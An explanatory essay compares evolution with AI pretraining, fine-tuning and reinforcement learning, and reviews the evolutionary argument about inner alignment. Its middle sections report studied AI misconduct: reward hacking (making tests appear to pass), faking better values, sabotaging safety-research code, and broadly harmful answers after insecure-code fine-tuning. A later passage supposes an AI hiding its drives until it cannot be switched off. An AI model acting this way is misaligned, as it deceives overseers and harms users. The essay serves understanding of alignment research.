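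Circuits from changing environments also adapted faster to some completely new goals. When Parter and colleagues made both kinds of circuit compete on goals with one unfamiliar operation, descendants of the circuits from changing environments took over in about 70% of runs. On randomly chosen goals, neither kind had an advantage. In a second model, which evolved the folded shapes of RNA molecules, variety helped with new combinations of familiar parts but not with unfamiliar parts.

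The flexible circuits usually needed more components than circuits built for one goal. Once the goal stopped changing, even slight selection for smaller circuits destroyed much of their flexibility within a few tens of generations.

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) looked for the conditions under which this works. In their simulation, a network of genes built a body with four parts, such as wings and antennae, each with two useful versions. The populations evolved under selection for only three of the eight target bodies. The researchers then gave the evolved networks random starting states to see which bodies they tended to produce.

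The results depended on how quickly the target changed. When it changed every two generations, the networks settled on a compromise that matched none of the three. When it changed every four million generations, they produced only the first target. When it changed every 40,000 generations, they could produce all three and three of the other five, though they rarely produced the new ones. Networks under moderate rates of change became better at past targets and worse at new ones as they evolved for longer. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting, and two of their standard remedies also worked on these networks. Adding noise to the targets helped a little. Reducing the organism's fitness slightly for each connection between genes worked much better, and the networks then produced all eight bodies. Too large a reduction stopped them from learning any structure.

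This supports Zador's suggestion that a small genome may help evolution find rules that generalise. It also gives a biological parallel to Amodei's observation that language models began to generalise when developers trained them on a broad sample of text. Variety is useful when later tasks share its structure. But no individual in either simulation learned anything in its lifetime. The genomes became able to evolve more easily, which is different from a brain becoming able to learn more quickly.

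### Reading as the reuse of an older ability

Reading is a good example of a recent skill that uses much older parts of the brain. Practised readers of very different scripts recognise written words with roughly the same patch of cortex, on the underside of the left hemisphere. Reading is too recent for selection to have put the patch there for that purpose. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explain this as neuronal recycling, in which learning to read puts existing cortex to a new use. In their account, the patch belongs to a region that already recognised objects and faces. It was suited to telling apart small, detailed shapes and had good connections to language areas.

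The older function still affects the new one. The visual system tends to treat an object and its mirror image as the same thing. This helps a person recognise an animal from either side, but it makes *b* and *d* easy to confuse, as many young children do. Brain scans suggest that this patch responds slightly less to faces in people who can read.

Learning to read is quite close to fine-tuning. Practice adjusts connections already used for related tasks, and the new skill may displace part of an old one, as sometimes happens when AI models are fine-tuned. But the starting point is less general than a base model. A child retrains a visual area that already has a particular function, and she needs speech, attention and a teacher to do it.

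### Whether humans are general learners

Reading is one of many skills that people didn't evolve for. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that humans can do modern tasks like running a company because the cognitive skills that evolved in ancestral environments generalised to them. A chief executive still has to learn the job, but she relies on abilities to plan, communicate and understand other people that evolved long before companies existed. On this account, humans are general learners because a fairly small set of skills is useful for a very wide range of work.

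Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, disagree. They describe humans as specialists who adapt exceptionally well within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for. Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human player ever, yet ordinary computers play far better, and programming one to do so is not especially hard. In their view, Carlsen looks good only compared with other people, who are all bad at chess. They argue that people feel like generalists because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

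Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They say the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real constraints people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

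Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the constraints, but judging people against all possible problems is an odd standard. Their argument rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem. The theorem gives patternless problems the same weight as problems with the regularities of the actual world. A learner could fail on the patternless ones and still do well on almost everything anyone cares about. The circuits that Parter and colleagues evolved were a small-scale example, with an advantage on structured goals but not on random ones.

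Chess also supports Ngo's point as much as that of Goldfeder and colleagues. Our ancestors didn't need to play it, but people learn it with the same brain they use for law or surgery. They may play poorly compared with a computer, but how well a learner can eventually perform is separate from how many different things it can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues accept much of this in practice, since they propose to judge AI by how fast it acquires new skills. The remaining disagreement is about how far human learning extends beyond the tasks that shaped it. Sutskever's examples of mathematics and programming suggest that it extends a long way, even if both reuse older abilities, as reading does.

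### What corresponds to pretraining and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning has a counterpart in lifetime learning, where practice adapts an existing network to a narrower skill. Broad pretraining has a partial counterpart in selection under varied conditions, which can produce a starting point that adapts quickly to related tasks. But there is no general rule that species evolve from generalists into specialists. Developers choose to pretrain first because narrow training works better on a model that has already learned a lot.

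Developers also keep the original base model after they specialise copies of it, whereas a species that splits into specialists leaves no unchanged copy of its ancestor to start again from.

The Baldwin effect changes what later generations start with, whereas ordinary fine-tuning leaves the base model as it was. Its closest AI counterpart is probably midtraining on records of tasks done with tools, which lets a model begin fine-tuning with abilities that earlier models gained only later in training. Developers can add such records deliberately, but evolution can't write a learned skill directly into the genes. As Hinton and Nowlan point out, that would require working out which genetic changes would lead a developing brain to the skill. Selection has to find those changes by trial and error.

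## What narrow fine-tuning does to a general model

Fine-tuning a general model on a narrow task might give it a new ability, or only make it use an existing one more reliably. It might also change how the model behaves outside the task. If fine-tuning only draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, it is a poor match for lifetime learning, which gives a child abilities she wasn't born with, such as reading. "Specialisation" is also a poor name for fine-tuning if training on a narrow task changes the model's behaviour everywhere.

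### Counting many attempts

A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts looks incapable of it on a test that allows one attempt. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90%, it seems to have learned something new, although the solution was already within its reach. Researchers therefore use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

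pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For example, suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves one in 30% of its attempts and the other in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Averaged over both problems, the scores are:

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
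| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The fine-tuned model is far more accurate on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test when given multiple attempts. The exact probability p that an attempt is correct is unknown, so researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often k attempts chosen at random from the n would include at least one correct attempt.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning selects

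*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

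Some of those successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest school mathematics questions that each could solve. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 questions it solved, and the trained model on 23 of its 25. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the similar results in programming, where a solution has to pass every unit test.

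Other experiments suggest that the model had the ability before training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains in mathematics from training on a single problem, which can't have taught the model much mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and finds that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. These were fairly easy cases, though, since the base model succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts.

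These findings don't apply to all fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model on reasoning written by a stronger one. The distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. Demonstrations can contain solutions that the model would almost never have produced itself, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce a solution only after the model produces it.

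### Longer training

Researchers at Nvidia argued that earlier reinforcement learning runs had been too short and covered too few kinds of task. In their ProRL project (2025), they trained a model for much longer on a wider range of problems and reported that it found solutions the starting model couldn't.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares some co-authors with ProRL, reports tests of the released models on 3,404 questions, with up to thousands of attempts at each. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. Most of the 48 were outside mathematics, which supports the view that reinforcement learning adds more where earlier training was thin. On one hard type of graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% at the first attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but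 both solved every puzzle when they had 2,048 attempts. So even a very large improvement can come from solving more reliably the problems a model could already solve.

### Whether the losses are real

The finding that base models overtake trained ones is less secure than it first appeared. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-examined nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed both a real gain with few attempts and a real loss with many, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for the number of models tested. Limits on answer length had also distorted the comparison. One starting model hit an 8,000-token limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version.

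Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with a much higher limit. Two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their starting model, but two with 7 billion showed no clear loss. Training affected individual problems very unevenly. One starting model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. On average, hard problems became easier. The losses came from 2–3% of the problems the starting model could solve, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

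*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why standard training can cause such losses. Developers often sample eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the model's success rate is probably around 1/8, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can make the model less varied. In the paper's experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

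*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a proof that any gain on a single attempt leads to a loss at some larger number of attempts. The proof depends on assumptions about how training moves probability between problems, and the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that developers can avoid the loss up to at least 256 attempts.

### How selection can build something new

The difference between selecting an ability and adding one is partly a matter of degree. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so no solution is entirely absent. Suppose a proof needs three steps, and the model finds each with a probability of 1%. It will find the whole proof about once in a million attempts, which is too rare for training to reinforce. If the developer also rewards the model for getting the first step right, it can learn that step from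 a few hundred attempts, then the next. The finished model can write a proof that it would almost never have found at the start, even though training only reinforced what the model had just produced.

Natural selection similarly can only favour variants that already exist, but it can accumulate them into an organ that no ancestor had. Rewards for partial success guide the search towards a full solution, as learning does in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

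The best controlled evidence comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue's *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on these problems improved single-attempt accuracy but left pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, unchanged. When they used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could only occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and on longer ones.

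The success of reinforcement learning also depended on what the model had seen in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues included a few very short problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, in some models' pretraining data. When these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed to extend the models' skills to that setting. At 1%, it worked even for problems with 20 operations.

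Researchers disagree about how much a model needs to learn before fine-tuning. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which models that knew two functions separately learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), models that knew the separate skills made no progress on combined problems until they had seen worked examples of combination. After seeing two-part examples, they could learn to solve problems with three to five parts. Qu found similar results in three small models, and concludes that the answer depends on whether complete solutions ever appear during training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) adds that frequent, accurate rewards can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows.

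Agents that use tools may gain more from reinforcement learning. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that need two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the starting model solved 77, the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and a version trained on demonstrations solved 73. Zhai and colleagues describe this as a real expansion of ability, but reinforcement learning gained only five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance. Its advantage over demonstrations is more convincing, because it solved nine questions that the demonstration-trained version missed and missed only one that version solved.

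Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion weights or fewer, many of them already fine-tuned before the comparison. In these models, reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities reliable. It also added new abilities in small steps, each building on what the model could already sometimes do. Much larger training runs may include more of these steps.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also damage skills it wasn't meant to change. Buckman treats this as a sign that gradient descent is unlike human learning, but the damage depends on the kind of fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in language models and models that control robots. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier skills much better.

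They found that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model's answers on the new task away from its original ones. They measure this with the KL divergence, one version of which is

sum over answers of q × log(q / p),

where p is an answer's probability before training and q its probability afterwards. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a short form 30% of the time, correctly in a long form 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer might leave the short and long forms at 75% and 25%, a divergence of 0.92. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that all use the long form would push it towards 100%, a divergence of 2.30. Both models now answer correctly every time, but the second has changed more than it needed to.

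Neither method always causes forgetting. Zhai and colleagues also tested their models on 100 mathematics problems, a subject that fine-tuning had not covered. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model trained by reinforcement solved 84, the same number as before fine-tuning, and the one trained on demonstrations solved 89. Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at parts of the subject it is trained on. Nguyen (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found that learning to solve some mathematics problems lowered the chance of solving others.

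### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change what researchers call a model's character, a consistent pattern in how it treats people and what it claims to value. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and his co-authors first described in February 2025. In their later *Nature* article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention.

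The model learned the task and wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also behaved differently in conversations unrelated to code. For example, when a user said she was fed up with her husband, it suggested having him killed. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

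Betley and colleagues ran three controls:

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code wasn't the cause.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it for a reason such as teaching, did not either.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but didn't show the same broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment*, a post about the original experiments, adds that the insecure-code model was much less likely to accept harmful requests than these models were.

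The teaching control is especially informative because the assistant's code was identical but implied something different about the assistant. Someone who hides a flaw from a person asking for help is careless or malicious, while someone who writes flawed code for a security class is helpful.

The effect isn't limited to code. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers too, mostly when the questions were formatted like the training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

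These rates depend heavily on the questions, so they don't predict how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. They also depend on the judgments of the language model that evaluated the answers. But the difference from the controls is large, and several research groups have found the effect in different models.

### Reward hacking at Anthropic

In the insecure-code experiments, researchers chose the bad examples, but Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes a similar effect from reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. For example, a model might make a test program exit early so that the tests appear to have passed.

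Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to have better values than it had, and sabotage code meant for safety research. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it acted on its own with tools.

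Researchers greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour by telling the model in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable in this setting, although the model still cheated there. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. It works much like the teaching control, by changing what the behaviour implies about the model. The forum post *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* likewise suggests that developers could manage the problem by stating more clearly what the training is for.

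*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment. A model may do well on standard questions but still misbehave when its context contains particular triggers, so developers should be careful about declaring the problem solved.

### Characters learned in pretraining

The leading explanation of these results is that fine-tuning selects a character the model already learned to imitate. Internet text includes the words of careful engineers, swindlers and fictional villains, and a model that predicts it well has to represent how each kind of person writes. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, thinks fine-tuning sometimes changes the model's conception of which character it is playing, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him.

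A calculation shows how this might work. Suppose a model starts out 90% likely to play a careful assistant, 9% a careless one and 1% a malicious one, and that these characters would write insecure code without saying so 1%, 20% and 60% of the time. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance that the character would write two such examples, then rescaling, gives about 1% for the careful assistant and 49% for each of the others. After ten examples, the malicious character is almost certain. But if the user asked for insecure code, a careful assistant would write it too, so the examples would barely change the starting probabilities.

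This fits the controls well, but it also predicts that after 6,000 examples the model should play the malicious character all the time, and GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only a fifth of the questions. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, and the character it produces seems to depend on the context. Betley and colleagues found, for example, that the model gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of code.

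Models' internal activity provides direct evidence of what narrow fine-tuning changes. Betley and colleagues describe research that found a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthens this pattern of internal activity, which then appears in unrelated conversations. Other researchers changed how misaligned a model was by adding or subtracting directions in its internal activity. In Llama 3.3, pushing the activity towards honesty reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20% and 25%. This suggests that these features help cause misalignment, but that dishonesty isn't the whole cause.

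There is also evidence that the character comes from pretraining. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model that had never gone through assistant training, and it also became misaligned after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. The model answered every question with code, so they put their questions inside a programming task, which made some answers hard to classify. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

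A personal blog post, also called *Emergent Misalignment*, compares the effect to an existing impulse that has lost its inhibition. That comparison is probably too strong, because pretraining supplies many characters and fine-tuning affects how likely each one is to appear.

### Belyaev's foxes

Selective breeding is a possible parallel. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes in Siberia, choosing those least fearful and aggressive towards people. Within a few generations, some foxes wagged their tails and sought human contact. In later generations, some also had white patches, floppy ears and curled tails, although Belyaev had selected only for behaviour. Many biologists took this as evidence for a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that appear together when mammals become tame.

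In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, published online in December 2019 and in print in 2020, Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged the claim that selection for tameness produced the other traits of the foxes in Belyaev's experiment. They traced the foxes to Canadian fur farms, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some of those foxes were already fairly tame, and some had white patches. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev, and other biologists disputed the criticism. The criticism weakens the claim about the other traits but doesn't cast doubt on the change in behaviour.

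The comparison with emergent misalignment is only an illustration, and the experiments on language models don't depend on it. In both cases, people selected for one thing and other things appeared to change with it. In breeding, this would be called a correlated response. The criticism even makes the cases look more alike in one respect, because the white patches, like the model's characters, existed before selection began.

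However, the causes are different in foxes and language models. Traits can change together in foxes because one gene affects several of them, or because genes for different traits are close together on a chromosome and are usually inherited together. In a small breeding population, a trait can also become common by chance. None of these causes requires the traits to have anything in common, and a white patch has no obvious connection to a friendly temperament. In a language model, behaviours probably change together because the same internal features help produce them, and the model learned those features from text in which the behaviours belong to the same kind of person.

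In the teaching control, training on identical code had different effects depending on why the user wanted it, whereas in a breeding experiment the same choice of parents has the same genetic effect whatever the breeder's reasons. Developers can therefore take the fox experiment as a reason to look for side effects, but they can't use it to predict which ones to expect.

### What "narrow" describes

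In narrow fine-tuning, only the training data is reliably narrow. The change to the weights can also be small. Betley and colleagues cite work that produced emergent misalignment with an adapter that only adds the product of two lists of numbers to a table of weights, the same shortcut as the most efficient version of EGGROLL. The effects were still broad because the model uses the same features in many situations.

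Fine-tuning usually affects a model's abilities more narrowly than its character. Training on search questions left mathematical ability almost unchanged, and training on arithmetic didn't carry over to a setting that was nearly absent from pretraining. Changes in character spread more easily because every conversation involves some way of treating the user, while few require a specific skill such as graph colouring. Fine-tuning a coding assistant only on code can therefore change how it answers a question about a marriage.

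## The argument that training will not produce the intended goals

Fine-tuning on insecure code changed how GPT-4o treated people in unrelated conversations. A much older argument, based on evolution, reaches a broader conclusion about training:

1. Evolution selected humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans don't pursue inclusive fitness. They pursue proxies for it, such as sex and sweet food, and many of them use contraception.
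3. Training an AI resembles the selection that produced humans.
4. Therefore, a trained AI will pursue something other than what its developers trained it for.

A proxy is something that went along with success during selection or training, and that the resulting animal or AI pursues in its place.

Training can also produce the wrong goals because developers reward the wrong thing. For example, they may want a chatbot to give true answers but score it on how much users like its answers. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment. In a failure of inner alignment, developers reward the right thing but the model still learns a different goal. The evolutionary argument is about inner alignment, so better rewards would not be enough to answer it.

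### How the argument developed

Yudkowsky has made versions of this argument since the 2000s. He drew on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who described organisms as carrying out adaptations rather than trying to maximise their fitness. For example, a child reaches for a sweet because she likes sugar, not because she has worked out how it will affect the number of grandchildren she has. She likes sugar because ancestors who liked ripe fruit were better fed.

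In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues restated the argument in terms of machine learning. They used the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and gave humans, produced by evolution, as an example. A mesa-optimizer's objective can produce the same behaviour as the developers' objective throughout training but different behaviour afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues treated this as a risk that depends on the task and the training method, not as a certainty.

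In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim, which they illustrate mainly with food. Our ancestors needed energy, and selection gave them a taste for sugar and fat. Their descendants invented ice cream, which those ancestors had never eaten, and then sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

A simple model shows why sucralose appeals to us. Suppose that an animal rates each food by

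a × sweetness + b × energy,

and that every food it meets has equal amounts of both. An animal that cares only about sweetness (a = 1, b = 0) then makes the same choices as one that cares only about energy (a = 0, b = 1). Both eat equally well, so selection has no reason to favour the one that cares about energy, and the outcome depends on which is easier to build. A tongue can detect sugar at once, while the energy in a food becomes available only after digestion. Now add a sweetener with five units of sweetness and no energy. The first animal gives it a rating of 5 and the second a rating of 0.

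The same thing could happen to a chatbot. If satisfied users usually thank it, a chatbot that seeks thanks will do as well in training as one that cares about its users. The two would behave differently only when the first found an easier way to get thanks, such as talking to simulated users.

But a developer who has thought of sucralose can include it in the training diet. A few sweet foods without energy would be enough to tell the two animals apart. Much of the disagreement about the argument is about whether developers can think of enough such cases in advance.

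Yudkowsky and Soares use ice cream to show how hard it is to predict what a proxy will lead to. One reply comes from *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI. The optimist thinks aliens who studied early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies. That seems right, though the aliens would have had more trouble predicting ice cream. How reassuring this is depends on how precisely a developer needs to know an AI's goals.

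### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion is that a selection process can produce something whose goals differ from the criterion for selection. One example is enough to establish this, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum post that rejects most uses of the analogy, accepts it. The strong conclusion is that this will happen with advanced AI and the result will be disastrous. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strong version, writing that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

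The strong conclusion follows from the weak one only if the difference in goals will be large and a large difference would be fatal. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that human survival may require getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right. If so, a goal picked at random would have about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being right, and training that made the AI somewhat more humanlike would hardly help. The optimist thinks small errors may matter less, just as a lost Shakespeare play reconstructed with a few wrong lines would keep most of its value. Human evolution does little to settle this disagreement, because it can't show how much of what people value would survive under an AI with slightly different goals.

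Both conclusions also assume that an AI will have goals in the relevant sense. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry thinks people use the word "goal" for two different things. In his view, animals have drives that last across situations, including a drive to stay alive, whereas AI systems have narrow targets that depend on the task, and a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. This describes chatbots reasonably well but is less convincing for AI agents, which developers train to pursue a task through many steps and around obstacles. An agent could also cause harm while pursuing the wrong target without having an animal's instinct for self-preservation.

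### Whether evolution selected for fitness

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, argues that the first premise misdescribes selection. In his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't itself the target. He gives the example of a breeder who has 100 moths and likes light-coloured ones. One gene, with a light version and a dark version, controls the moths' colour.

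| Copies of the gene | Moths | Moths the breeder allows to breed |
|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 |
| One light, one dark | 48 | 36 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 |

The light version rises from 60% of copies to 67.5% in the next generation. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the average light copy leaves 45 copies of itself and the average dark copy leaves 32.5. These are the fitnesses of the two versions. The breeder was trying to produce light moths, not fitness, and the numbers only measure how much she favoured them. The calculation would be the same if birds had eaten the other moths.

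The favoured trait can also change. When soot darkened English cities, dark peppered moths were harder for birds to see and became common. When the air became cleaner, light moths recovered. Some bacteria go through a longer cycle. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote can kill its rivals. Once every survivor has the antidote, the poison is a waste of energy and the bacteria lose it. The antidote is then useless, so they lose that too, and the poison works again.

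On this view, selection favoured ancestors who wanted sex and children and who protected their children, and most people still have these desires. Training an AI to care about people would be more like selecting humans to care about their children than like selecting them for fitness. Sotala cautiously suggests that evolution may therefore be weak evidence that trained goals last.

The first premise can also mislead people about what selection spreads. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that "gene" can mean a unit of inheritance or a stretch of DNA. If selection favoured making as many DNA molecules as possible, animals would gain by packing spare copies of their genome into every cell, which would take very few resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their DNA, because selection spreads heritable traits rather than molecules. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people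 care about genes, though they allow that people may care about passing on some of their traits. But in the sense that matters for selection, passing on genes means passing on inherited traits.

This is a good correction, but it applies to less of human motivation than it might seem to. Someone who hopes her grandchildren will have her sense of humour wants something that selection could favour, but she doesn't choose her career or friends by how much they would spread her inherited traits.

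The AI researcher Leo Gao accepted most of Sotala's biology but still defended the analogy. He argued that the colours selection favours in wild moths aren't arbitrary. A moth breeder picks a colour, and her choice determines which moths are fit, but in nature selection favours whichever colour helps moths survive and reproduce in their surroundings. Survival and reproduction are therefore a more consistent description of what selection favours than any particular colour.

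Changing targets don't distinguish evolution from all AI training either. Gao's example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its best tactics may change as its opponents improve, but it always earns its reward by winning. Sotala replied that the bacteria's situation is stranger, as if AlphaGo sometimes earned its reward by losing.

More importantly, Gao said the argument requires only that selection kept certain drives because they led to reproduction in ancestral conditions, and that the same drives now have different results. Fitness doesn't have to be a target. Sotala agreed with this version. It explains the sucralose example just as well and avoids treating evolution as an agent with a plan. But it no longer suggests that evolution pursued one simple goal with great force and failed completely, which is much of what made the original version alarming.

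Sotala and Gao still disagreed about how far behaviour can change when drives stay the same. Gao observed that curiosity, altruism and the fear of death don't dictate the methods people use. People with these old drives eradicated smallpox, though for most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Similarly, an AI might please people during training because of some odd drive, then behave very differently once they could no longer switch it off. Sotala answered that ancient people would have understood why anyone would want to destroy a disease. If an AI's goals changed as little as that, he thinks people would mostly be happy with the results. But ancient people shared the drives behind the smallpox campaign, so we can't infer from their approval how an AI with a strange drive would behave.

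### Whether humans have abandoned fitness

Jacob Cannell, another critic of the argument, thinks human evolution is an example of successful alignment. There are more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. If selection trained humans to leave descendants, they have done very well at it.

Sotala adds that limiting family size isn't new. He cites research on the Ache, foragers in Paraguay who killed about a fifth of their children, and the Ayoreo of Bolivia, where one study found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry and feed young children for years, while farmers can put them to work and tend to have larger families. Sotala concludes that people have always weighed children against other things they want, and that modern people may be doing the same in new conditions. He also cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of respondents neither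 had children nor wanted any. The desire for children is more than a side effect of the desire for sex.

On the other side, birth rates have fallen sharply in many countries where people can easily choose how many children to have. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and South Korean women have fewer than one on average. At 0.8, each generation would be about 38% as large as the one before, and after three generations about 5% would remain. Birth rates probably won't stay this low for that long, since people may change their policies or their minds, and selection will favour inherited traits that lead people to have more children in modern conditions. But the decline shows that a large population won't necessarily stay large.

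Population size is also a poor measure of what individuals are trying to do. Human numbers grew mainly because farming, sanitation and medicine fed more people and kept more children alive. A man who really wanted to spread his genes would be eager to donate to a sperm bank, because he could have dozens of children without raising any of them, but very few men are.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive, since our other interests helped build the industrial economy that supports so many people. That may be true of the drives our ancestors needed, but it doesn't explain the lack of interest in donating sperm, which requires almost nothing of the donor. One reader replied that people have far more children than chance would produce and far fewer than they could, so whether to call them aligned is a matter of interpretation.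 The same reader would probably call an AI misaligned if it followed its training goal only this closely.

The second premise is therefore true in the sense the argument requires. People don't organise their lives around fitness, even now that they understand it. But they still care about things related to fitness. Most parents love their children, and would resist a drug that removed this love even if it made their lives easier. The human case is better evidence that an AI's goals will drift somewhat than that they will become unrecognisable to people.

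### Whether training has the same limits as selection

Even if the first two premises are true, evolution may have failed to make people care about fitness for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. No human had the concept of inclusive fitness until Hamilton worked it out in the 1960s, so selection couldn't have attached a desire to it. A genome would have had to build a brain that developed the concept whatever the person's upbringing and cared about it above everything else. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* regards this as plainly impossible for a genome, and concludes that evolution's failure is extremely weak evidence that people who train the network itself will fail too.

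Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar case against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They object, as Pope did, that selection adjusts genes while gradient descent adjusts the network itself, and they apply this objection to goals. They think upbringing is the better comparison, and point out that a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too.

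Upbringing doesn't always work so well. Parents who punish lying may raise an honest child, or one who lies only when the parents won't find out. Both children behave the same way in front of their parents, much as the two animals in the sweetness example ate the same foods.

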